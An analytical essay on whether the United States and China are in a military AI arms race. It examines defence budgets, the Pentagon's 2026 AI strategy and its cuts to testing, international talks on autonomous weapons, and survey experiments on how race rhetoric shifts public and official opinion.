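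Scharre applied Wallace's definition of an arms race, which sets a threshold of 10 percent growth a year. He accepted that the United States and China were arguably comparable rivals whose policies depended on each other, but judged their spending on military AI far too small to count as a race. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 percent of the total.

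Scharre still thought that believing in a race could do harm, mainly by leading militaries to skimp on testing. Officers want reliable weapons, but they may accept risks they would otherwise refuse if they think a rival is about to field something first. Nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology, so an organisation in a hurry can easily convince itself that the risk is small. One of his examples is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, and in April 2000 a crash caused by that effect killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Militaries also cut corners without a race, so relaxed testing does not by itself prove that one is under way.

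Robert Work, the main architect of the Third Offset, was also worried about speed in battle. In 2016 he asked how the United States should respond if its rivals built machines that made decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad". Each side might hand more decisions to machines just to keep up, and neither would gain. Such a contest might cost very little, so Wallace's test would miss it.

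### What the budgets show

American spending on military AI and autonomy has grown a lot since Scharre wrote. The Pentagon does not publish one consistent series on this spending, so the figures below cover different things.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | $ billion | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research, outside estimate | 5 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | AI, Pentagon request | 0.8 | 0.1% |
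| 2024 | AI, Pentagon request | 1.8 | 0.2% |
| 2026 | Autonomous systems, Pentagon request | 13.4 | 1.3% |
| 2027 | Autonomy, drones and supply under attack, Pentagon request | 53.6 | 3.6% |

The first two rows are a year apart and differ by a factor of six, which shows how much the figures depend on what people count as AI. The request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, growing by about 31 percent a year. That is well above Wallace's threshold, but spending on almost any new category of equipment grows quickly when it starts at a tenth of a percent of the budget.

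The last two rows mostly cover drones. About $9.4 billion of the 2026 request was for unmanned aircraft, and only $200 million was specifically for AI and automation. The 2027 figure comes from DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The same article reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones, received $225.9 million in 2026, and that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it in 2027. The office took over from Replicator, a Biden administration drone programme that had struggled to meet its targets and suffered a string of test failures, according to DroneXL (2026).

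Congress looks unlikely to provide most of the drone money the Pentagon wants. The bulk of it depended on a separate $350 billion bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). In June, Novelly reported that senior senators were doubtful (*'A terrible risk'*, 2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The Senate's own bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). Of that, $3 billion would go to the drone office, about a twentieth of what the Pentagon wanted for it.

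Total American spending is just as hard to judge. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the $1.5 trillion request 42 percent above the 2026 budget, which would be arms-race growth by any definition. The Senate bill comes to about $1.07 trillion, roughly a fifth more than the $901 billion that The Star's *The AI race* (2026) gives for 2026. But Congress had also voted a large one-off sum for defence in 2025, and much of it counted towards the 2026 total. If one includes that money, the Senate bill would raise spending by only a few percent, or somewhat more after adding the nuclear weapons and construction that other bills pay for. Whether American spending growth passes Wallace's threshold therefore depends on what Congress passes and how one treats the one-off money.

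Contracts are not a much better guide than budgets. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* reports that the Pentagon's AI contracts have a potential value of $90.7 billion, up 1,605 percent since 2024. Potential value is the most a contract could pay if the government used every option, and the government may never spend much of that money. Brookings counts any new federal contract with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description as an AI contract, so its measure will rise sharply if officials and contractors start adding "AI" to descriptions of work they would have done anyway.

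Much less is known about China. Its official defence budget for 2025 was 1.78 trillion yuan, or about $245 billion. Its total spending has grown by about 7 percent a year, below Wallace's threshold, and there is no sign of a jump since the Americans started asking for more money. The usual estimate for AI alone, now several years old, is that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year around 2020. Researchers added up public contracts, which leave out most research and anything secret, so they thought the true figure was probably higher.

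For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul read thousands of purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many had short deadlines, and a summary by Hvylya quotes the researchers as describing "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation". If the PLA's experiments are cheap, low spending is weak evidence of how hard it is trying. Purchase requests also show only what units wanted, and experts told Euronews (*Inside China's race to militarise artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the extent of China's military AI remained unclear despite its public displays of drones and robot dogs.

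By Wallace's definition, the United States and China are not in an arms race over military AI. Both sides would have to show abnormal growth at once, and only the American side shows any sign of it, mostly in a budget request that Congress has not granted. The growth would also have to come from the rivalry, and some of it does. *Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China* (2026), from Costs of War, estimates that the United States spent $3.4 trillion on military competition with China between 2012 and 2024. But the wars in Ukraine and Iran influenced what the Pentagon wanted to buy in 2026 at least as much as the rivalry did.

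Scharre's argument that states are not arms racing in military AI is less secure than it was. He could point to AI's 0.7 percent share of the Pentagon's budget, but the Pentagon has now requested several times that share for autonomy alone. If Congress had funded the 2027 request and China had matched it, there would have been an arms race in drones, whatever happened to total budgets. The current situation still looks more like the security dilemma he described.

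### From a commission to a command

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress created in 2018, is the best place to look for the effect of this language on American spending. Eric Schmidt chaired it, with Robert Work as his deputy. In its final report of March 2021, the commission told Congress that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." It said AI would change war and the balance of power, and that China might take the lead within a decade. It recommended that the armed forces be ready for AI by 2025 and that the Pentagon increase its spending on AI research about five-fold, to at least $8 billion a year.

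The effect of the language is fairly easy to isolate in this case because the commission had no recent great-power war to point to. Russia did not launch its full-scale invasion of Ukraine until the following year, so the commission's argument had to rest on the technology and the rival. Congress adopted many of its recommendations on organisation and staffing, and the Pentagon created a single office for data and AI in 2022. But the Pentagon's request for AI reached only $1.8 billion in 2024 and stayed there in 2025, less than a quarter of what the commission wanted. The two may have counted different things, as the table suggests, but a shortfall this large is probably real. A prominent panel's warning about a revolution and a named rival may have helped to double a small budget line, but it did not produce anything close to the increase the panel thought necessary.

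The next large step was Replicator, in August 2023. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She named China, whose advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people the systems were meant to offset. By then, Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do. Replicator cost about $500 million a year, most of which the Pentagon moved from other programmes.

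Pete Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 relies much more on the idea of a revolution. In this memo to senior leaders of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, he wrote that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". In the next sentence he called this transformation "a race". He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one for drone swarms and another for AI agents that help to plan campaigns and strikes. Each project had to show results within six months.

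Hegseth referred only to "adversaries" and named no country. He said the United States was ahead but gave no evidence about how close anyone else was. The memo's classified annex may contain more. He mentioned two decades of combat only as a source of data that no other military could copy. So of the three possible reasons for hurrying (a revolution, a particular rival, or lessons from battle), the public text relies almost entirely on the first.

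The strategy came with little new money. Hegseth planned to pay for it out of existing programmes, the one-off sum from 2025 and a reserve held back from other budgets. He also told officials to review the funding of any exercise that did not make meaningful use of AI, which gives commanders a reason to add AI to an exercise whether or not it helps.

The same thing happened in June. The White House issued an executive order and a national security memorandum telling the government to adopt AI faster, but its $87.6 billion emergency budget request later that month had no dedicated money for the software they required, as Lackey (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Much military software is funded from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and the war with Iran, which was supposed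 to have proved the value of AI, had drained them. Lackey admits that his firm sells planning software to the armed forces, so he wants those accounts refilled. But his complaint is easy to believe, because it runs against the idea that grand language brings in money.

Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Its job is to advance autonomous and robotic systems across all the services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*), and each service will set up its own branch (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A 30 November memo requires the Pentagon to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and the command to start operating by 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According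 to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate what powers he can if Congress does not pass the necessary laws in time.

The team building the command is called Project Agincourt. In his speech, Hegseth said that at Agincourt in 1415 a smaller English army beat the French with "a new technology", the longbow. This is a clear example of revolution framing, but it is poor history. English archers had beaten the French at Crécy in 1346, so the longbow was not new to the French, and Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. Biddle's account of the 1991 Gulf War, in which a good weapon does most harm to an enemy who makes mistakes, fits Agincourt better.

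The command's official mission, which is more modest than its name, is to help the forces and industry "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win the "cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. The mission statement does not mention a rival country. The reasoning clearly comes from Ukraine, where a drone costing hundreds of dollars can destroy a tank. Officials were more open about this when they presented the 2027 budget in April. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", and Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to "what's going on in Ukraine".

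Congress gives different reasons for spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats, and mentions "technological changes in warfare" only in passing. It then discusses problems that American operations in 2026 had exposed, above all a shortage of munitions. The bill provides $47.2 billion for munitions, more than seven times what it provides for drones. The committee also complained that the administration kept asking for one-off sums instead of steady annual budgets.

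The people who control funding mostly cite rivals and recent wars to justify spending, and have given little money to programmes that rest on the promise of a revolution. The language of revolution has had more effect inside the Pentagon, where a secretary can create projects, rename offices and set deadlines without a vote. The command may still be worth having, since Ukraine and Russia both created drone branches because they needed them, without having to be persuaded that drones were a revolution.

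### Faster approval, less testing

Scharre warned in 2021 that people who believed in a race would take shortcuts on safety. In January 2026 Hegseth made this official policy, writing under the heading "Speed Wins" that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk.

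Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" the department had to eliminate, together with rules on data sharing, contracts and hiring. Officials were to treat decisions about risk "as if we were at war". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by law. Commercial AI models had to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, and this was to be a main criterion in choosing suppliers. Hegseth also ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, so that companies could not add limits of their own. "Responsible AI", which had covered testing and human oversight under the previous administration, now meant models free of "ideological 'tuning'".

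The 30-day rule is the clearest example of what Scharre feared. Companies release new models every few months, and each can fail in ways the last one did not. A month is a short time to find out how a model behaves with classified data and an enemy trying to fool it. In 2019 RAND had already judged the Pentagon's methods for testing AI to be "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

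There is a reasonable case for removing some of the barriers. Pentagon approvals for new software can take many months, and soldiers can also die because they went without something that works. Whitney said that drones now change in weeks, while ordinary defence production takes years. The waivers do not cover anything that Congress has put into law, and some of the barriers, such as offices that refuse to share data with each other, have nothing to do with safety. But Hegseth's memo put all the barriers into one list and gave the race as the reason for removing them all.

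Directive 3000.09, an important Pentagon rule on autonomous weapons, is a policy, not a law. It requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force and that senior officials review some weapons before development and again before use. A speaker from the Senate, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, said that the Pentagon was joining AI targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

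The memo is much better evidence than a speech would be that talk of a race caused some of this, because it is an order to subordinates that gives the race as the reason for waiving requirements. It meets the second of the four tests more fully than any other American document in this account. But Hegseth already disliked many of these rules. In May 2025 he had cut the office that oversees operational testing by about half, citing waste and duplication. The race may have been his justification rather than his motive. Even so, a testing office would find that justification hard to answer, since any delay can be described as helping the enemy.

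Shortcuts of this kind are also cheap, since Congress does not have to find $8 billion for a waiver, and that may be why the language has more effect on them than on budgets. A rival who reads the order has reason to think that American systems will arrive sooner and with less testing, and may be tempted to take the same shortcuts. Scharre expected claims of an arms race to make everyone less safe in this way, and he advised governments not to make them.

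There is less evidence of this from China. The PLA's short deadlines suggest haste, but experimenting quickly does not mean fielding untested weapons, and Chinese officers often write about unreliable data and the need for a human commander. The American commission predicted in 2021 that Russia and China would probably test their systems less rigorously than the United States. Nobody has publicly shown whether they have.

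### How China has responded

The PLA's interest in AI cannot be a response to Hegseth's strategy. Chinese writing about intelligentized warfare goes back many years, and the purchase requests that Probasco and colleagues studied date from 2023 and 2024. RAND (2026) connects the PLA's AI programme to its aim of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century, an aim that also predates the strategy. It is too early to see whether the strategy has affected what China buys.

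Chinese officials' public statements on AI are mild. In June 2026 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). In September her colleague Guo Jiakun was asked about American AI companies that called China a threat, and said that spreading such stories was in nobody's interest (China.com, 2026). Two days later the defence minister, Dong Jun, warned against a "zero-sum mindset" at a security conference in Beijing (Hürriyet Daily News, *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead*).

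These statements should not count for much, because a country that is behind has good reason to want the leader to slow down, and a country that only pretends to want restraint says the same things as one that means it, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

Victor Gao, a vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, was blunter. At a conference in Malaysia in September he accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and said, "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026)). Gao does not speak for the government, but he had picked up the Americans' own word, "dominance". Hegseth's memo repeatedly uses the phrase "military AI dominance", and the official announcement, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military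 AI Dominance*, promised to make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". Hegseth probably meant this to spur on a slow bureaucracy, and an American reader may take it that way. A Chinese planner can't be sure of that, and the safe assumption is that the United States wants superiority and will use it.

### Talks and rules

The 2021 commission is remembered for calling on the United States to race, but it also asked the government to state that only people could decide to use nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The Biden administration made that commitment in 2022. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

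In this case, talk of a revolution seems to have helped. The people who thought AI would transform war were also the ones who worried early about AI in nuclear command, and they put the idea on the agenda. But the promise was easy to make, because neither government wanted a machine to launch its missiles. In the two-state model, the danger was large, both sides believed in it, and going first offered almost no gain. The statement is also only one sentence, with no means of checking it. It does not cover AI that warns of an attack or recommends a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might follow such advice without much thought.

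Fewer countries now endorse the non-binding texts produced by the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

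The last summit took place less than a month after Hegseth had told his department that speed wins, so it would have been surprising if his officials had signed a text about caution. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to be the only ones bound by them. We would expect this if they had come to believe that AI would be decisive. But strained relations between Washington and its European allies also kept some countries from signing, and China refused in 2024, well before the American strategy. The language is therefore at most part of the explanation.

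Rules on autonomous weapons have taken longest. Governments began to discuss them in 2013 under a UN convention on particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, where any member can block a decision. Campaigners have used revolution language from the start. The researchers' letter of 2015 compared autonomous weapons to gunpowder and nuclear arms to frighten governments into a ban. The comparison got their attention, but it also implied that these weapons could decide wars, which gave every defence ministry a reason to want them. The letter could restrain governments only if they feared the weapons more than being without them, and the largest military powers did not.

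Most smaller states, which cannot win such a race, supported rules. In November 2025, 156 countries backed a resolution on the subject in a committee of the UN General Assembly and five opposed it. The United States and Russia were among the five, although the United States had supported similar resolutions in the two previous years. The weapons had changed little, but the United States had a new government that talked constantly of dominance. That government also distrusted UN agreements, so it might well have voted the same way even if it had not believed in an AI revolution.

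On 21 November 2026 the members of the convention agreed in Geneva to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules. Under the compromise, experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

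The war in Ukraine probably did more for this agreement than any warning about a military revolution, because it turned a hypothetical weapon into one diplomats could see on the news every night. It also made the agreement weaker. Russia is fighting with these drones now, and the Pentagon is planning a command around them, so neither wants a ban on them. The superpowers did roughly the same in the nuclear age, when they agreed to limit weapons they both feared or could do without and kept building the ones they relied on.

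If the experts finish on time, governments will have a draft to debate in late 2028, more than a year after Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating.

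## Does hearing about an AI race change what people want their governments to do?

Researchers can use survey experiments to test how talk of an AI race affects what people want their governments to do, which historians cannot do for the naval scare of 1909. They randomly assign people to groups, give each group different wording and compare their answers. Any difference comes from the wording or from chance. Few researchers have run such experiments on AI competition, and those who have mostly tested ordinary Americans. Plain polls are much more common, but they measure opinions without showing what caused them.

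### The 2018 experiment

The experiment closest to this question is in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a study for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. In June 2018 the survey firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults. Everyone read a short news item that began, "Leading analysts believe that an 'AI arms race' is beginning". According to the item, the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. About a quarter read nothing else and served as the control group. Each of the others read one more message, chosen at random.

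The message about staying ahead of China said some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI, especially for military use. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not fully understand or control, causing catastrophic accidents. It ended with Elon Musk calling national competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three". The common-humanity message repeated this warning word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking saying that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and also that researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

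Everyone then rated two statements in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI "to make sure it doesn't fall behind China's", even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table gives the percentages who agreed and disagreed. The rest were neutral or didn't know.

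| Extra message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49 | 14 | 49 | 16 |
| Stay ahead of China | 48 | 17 | 46 | 19 |
| Risk of war | 46 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| Common humanity | 50 | 13 | 51 | 15 |

Zhang and Dafoe found a statistically significant effect only for the war-risk message, and only on support for military investment. The message about staying ahead of China did not raise support for investment.

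The web version, Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports the war-risk effect as a decrease "by 27%", which is easy to misread as 27 percentage points. The share of people who agreed fell by about 3 points, and the share who disagreed rose by about 6. The 27 percent is probably a fall in the average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from 2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree". Leaving out people who didn't know, the average was 0.62 in the control group and 0.43 among those who read the warning. If the people who didn't know are given the overall average instead of being left out, the fall is 27 percent.

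A percentage fall means little on a scale whose midpoint is zero. If the control group had averaged 0.2, the same shift would have been a fall of more than 90 percent. The shift is less than 5 percent of the scale's four-point length. Zhang and Dafoe describe it better in their summary, where they write that the message "slightly decreases support".

Even this small effect may be a fluke. By a rough calculation, luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in sixty. But testing three messages on two statements makes six comparisons, so the chance of at least one gap this large is nearer one in ten. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation, yet it did not lower support for investment. If the war-risk effect was real, it probably either came from Musk's line about World War Three or was offset in the common-humanity message by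 Hawking's hopeful ending.

Many people did not see cooperating with China and having more military AI as alternatives. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of only −0.05 between people's answers to the two statements, so whether someone wanted to cooperate was almost no guide to whether they also wanted more military AI. Among those who had read the war-risk message, the correlation was still very weak, at −0.12.

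The main limit of the experiment is that everyone, including the control group, first read that an arms race was beginning. Both statements also mentioned the arms race, and one of them mentioned falling behind. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured the effect of telling people more about a race they had just heard about, but not the effect of calling it a race. They found that a patriotic message added nothing, but the opening sentence could have had a large effect or none.

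*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a smaller online experiment in which 42 people from an online AI discussion group estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation. Those who had first imagined a crisis over a Chinese AI breakthrough gave estimates 5 to 9 points higher. Two similar experiments, with 39 and 40 people, did not significantly change attitudes to cooperation, and all three were too small to be conclusive.

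### If another country builds them first

Gallup ran a larger survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the national commission on AI. Gallup asked whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 percent supported this and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Strong support roughly doubled, to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), which also reports that Gallup questioned 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025.

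By these figures, about four in ten Americans would support building the weapons whether or not others did, about one in three would oppose it even if others built them, and about one in seven would support it only in response. That last group has the same preferences as the hunters in the stag hunt, so beliefs about the other side matter most for them.

This poll is only indirect evidence that talk of a race changes what people want, because Gallup changed what the rival did. A person who wants a weapon because an enemy has it may be reasoning well. But saying that the country is in a race implies that a rival is developing the technology too, and people who believe this may react as they did to Gallup's second question. The effect would probably be smaller, since some listeners would doubt the claim. Respondents could also take "other countries" to mean any country from Canada to North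 Korea, while the headline on the Axios article narrowed it to China.

The same poll found that 87 percent of Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. So most of those who opposed the weapons in the first question already expected hostile use of AI. They changed their minds only when the question mentioned a rival's weapons. This suggests that people don't always apply their beliefs about rivals. If so, a politician could change opinion just by reminding them.

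### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Americans want their country to lead in AI, though how strongly they say so depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June. American leadership was extremely or very important to 43 percent, somewhat important to 34 percent, and not too important or not at all important to 22 percent. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated it at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent rated it 10. Including the "somewhat important" answers raises Pew's total to 77 percent, which is closer to RAND's 72 percent.

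RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications rated American leadership as more important, even after controlling for sex, age and education, but were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND concluded that people want the United States to lead mainly because they see an opportunity, and that worry about China comes from their feelings about China rather than about AI. This is a correlation, so something else about people who know more about AI, such as their jobs, might explain it. Still, it suggests that some people want to lead without being afraid of losing. RAND also noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, became the most downloaded app in the American app stores in January 2025, so worry about China does not stop many people from using Chinese products.

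More Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is. In Pew's survey 36 percent put China ahead, 12 percent put the United States ahead, 18 percent thought they were level, and 33 percent weren't sure. Most experts would put the United States ahead, at least in the strongest models. The public's mistake predates the current talk of dominance. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked half their sample to rate American AI research and the other half Chinese research. 46 percent rated the American research above average or best in the world, and 53 percent rated the Chinese research that highly. A public that already believes it is losing may be easier to frighten, as happened in Britain in 1909 and in the United States before the 1960 election.

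Pew also found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought leadership in AI was extremely or very important. President Trump has said repeatedly that the country is in a race for AI dominance, so Republicans may be taking the idea from him. They may also have cared more about military and economic strength to begin with. A single poll can't separate these explanations.

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered US voters preferred stricter regulation of AI even if China might take the lead. Change Research, the polling firm where Swartz works, ran the survey in April 2026. A year earlier, it had found majorities both for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Like the people in the 2018 experiment, voters want both and give up the lead only when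 they have to choose.

The margin in favour of regulation varies a good deal with the wording of the question. In a March 2026 poll of 1,000 voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), 43 percent thought it riskier to let companies develop AI with little regulation, and 33 percent thought it riskier to impose strict rules that might let a country like China lead. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 57 percent of likely voters wanted to ban a local data centre if the alternative was one without AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did if the alternative came with safeguards. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and tested its preferred policy against weak alternatives, so its largest majorities (78 percent to 8 for mandatory standards over no regulation) deserve less weight than the data centre comparison.

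America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, ran the poll that comes closest to testing the effect of a warning about China. It asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while 50 percent still wanted limits. The poll had no control group, so we can't know how many people would have changed their answer just because they were asked twice. Some people also guess what answer a pollster wants after a paragraph about Chinese dominance. But the rise is similar in size to Gallup's, and both are several times larger than any effect in the 2018 experiment, where everyone had heard about China before answering.

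### Outside the United States

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The researchers randomly varied whether the proposals aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let them estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

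People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, and the gap was similar for war and the workplace. China was the only country where the preference for safety was too weak to rule out chance. Chinese respondents also preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. The British, Germans, Indians, Brazilians and South Africans preferred international rules. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries that would have to agree on limits. Lundgren and Tallberg did not compare people who were told about a race with people who were not, so rivalry is only one possible explanation.

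Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, 1,000 of them in China, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human involvement. People accepted most of the uses, and support was higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe. The fully automatic system was the least popular in every country. American polls found similar reluctance. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75 percent of 2,200 adults wanted human judgment in decisions about lethal force. ITIF (2026) found that 49 percent would research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, while 21 percent would deploy them.

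People who thought AI was good for society were the most likely to support its military use, followed by people with hawkish views on force. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that the security dilemma may explain this, since people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may also think their country cannot do without it. Another explanation they offer is that some people regard AI as important and so rate both its benefits and its risks highly. They cannot tell from their survey which explanation is right. If the first one holds, a campaign about the dangers of military AI could increase support for it.

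Their results on trust count against the idea that fear of China drives opinion. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more favourable to military AI. Distrust of China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. Europeans had watched Russia's war against a neighbour for almost four years, whereas the threat from China is mostly a forecast. This fits what happened in China, where the Gulf War and Kosovo influenced military planners more than talk did. But the link with distrust of Russia was weak, and distrust is only a rough measure of fear.

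### What officials think

Governments often do what the public opposes. In July 2026 YouGov found that 55 percent of Americans opposed raising the defence budget from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion, and 30 percent favoured it. Senate appropriators still wrote a bill for nearly that amount. Hegseth's order to waive barriers to military AI did not need public support either, and few voters have heard of it.

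Public opinion matters more when politicians can use it, as the Admiralty's supporters did in 1909. Opinion polls can therefore show whether the public would resist a government that wants to race, or whether a government that wants to slow down could survive politically. The American polls suggest that a government could survive slowing down, at least until a rival visibly moves ahead. Polls can't show whether the people who write budgets and war plans believe what they say in public.

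Officials may react differently from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, university education and professional jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified military targets with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and there was some evidence that the cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Training seems to help with that task, but it may not make people less easily swayed by a speech about losing an AI race.

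The best evidence on the views of American officials is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Among all respondents, 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 96 percent said that a person must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56 percent wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation. According to the foreword, their preferred balance between speed and safety "is already tilted toward caution".

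This finding is almost the opposite of the Pentagon's January strategy, which held that moving too slowly was the greater risk. One reason may be that the think tank recruited people who already worked on these issues, and someone who spends a career on AI risk is likely to worry about it. More than 93 percent of respondents had dealt with AI policy, and the survey was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. The results also do not show how many respondents have the power to make decisions.

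Officials who prefer caution might still vote to race if they expect China to. The survey did not include a question about what respondents would do if the other side went ahead, and that question changed people's answers in Gallup's sample. Those who worry about escalation with China might be the first to argue for restraint or for being better armed when it comes.

### An experiment that would settle it

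Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing how the language of race or revolution affects officials in any country, or Chinese respondents of any kind. A simple design would give everyone the same plain account of what a military AI system can do, what it costs and how often it fails. Three additions would each go to an independently chosen random half of respondents: a statement that AI will decide future wars, a statement that the two countries are in an AI arms race, and a report that the rival has already fielded the system. Comparing the eight resulting versions would separate the effect of the slogans from the effect of the rival's action, which no existing study does.

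The follow-up questions should avoid the phrases "arms race" and "fall behind". Respondents could divide a fixed budget between AI weapons and other needs, and decide how many months of testing to require. They should also estimate how likely the rival is to build the system, and how badly off their country would be without it. If the word "race" raises the first estimate, it is influencing respondents by changing their beliefs about the rival. If "decide future wars" raises the second, it is changing their beliefs about the weapon. If the budget changes but neither estimate does, respondents are probably giving the answers they think are expected.

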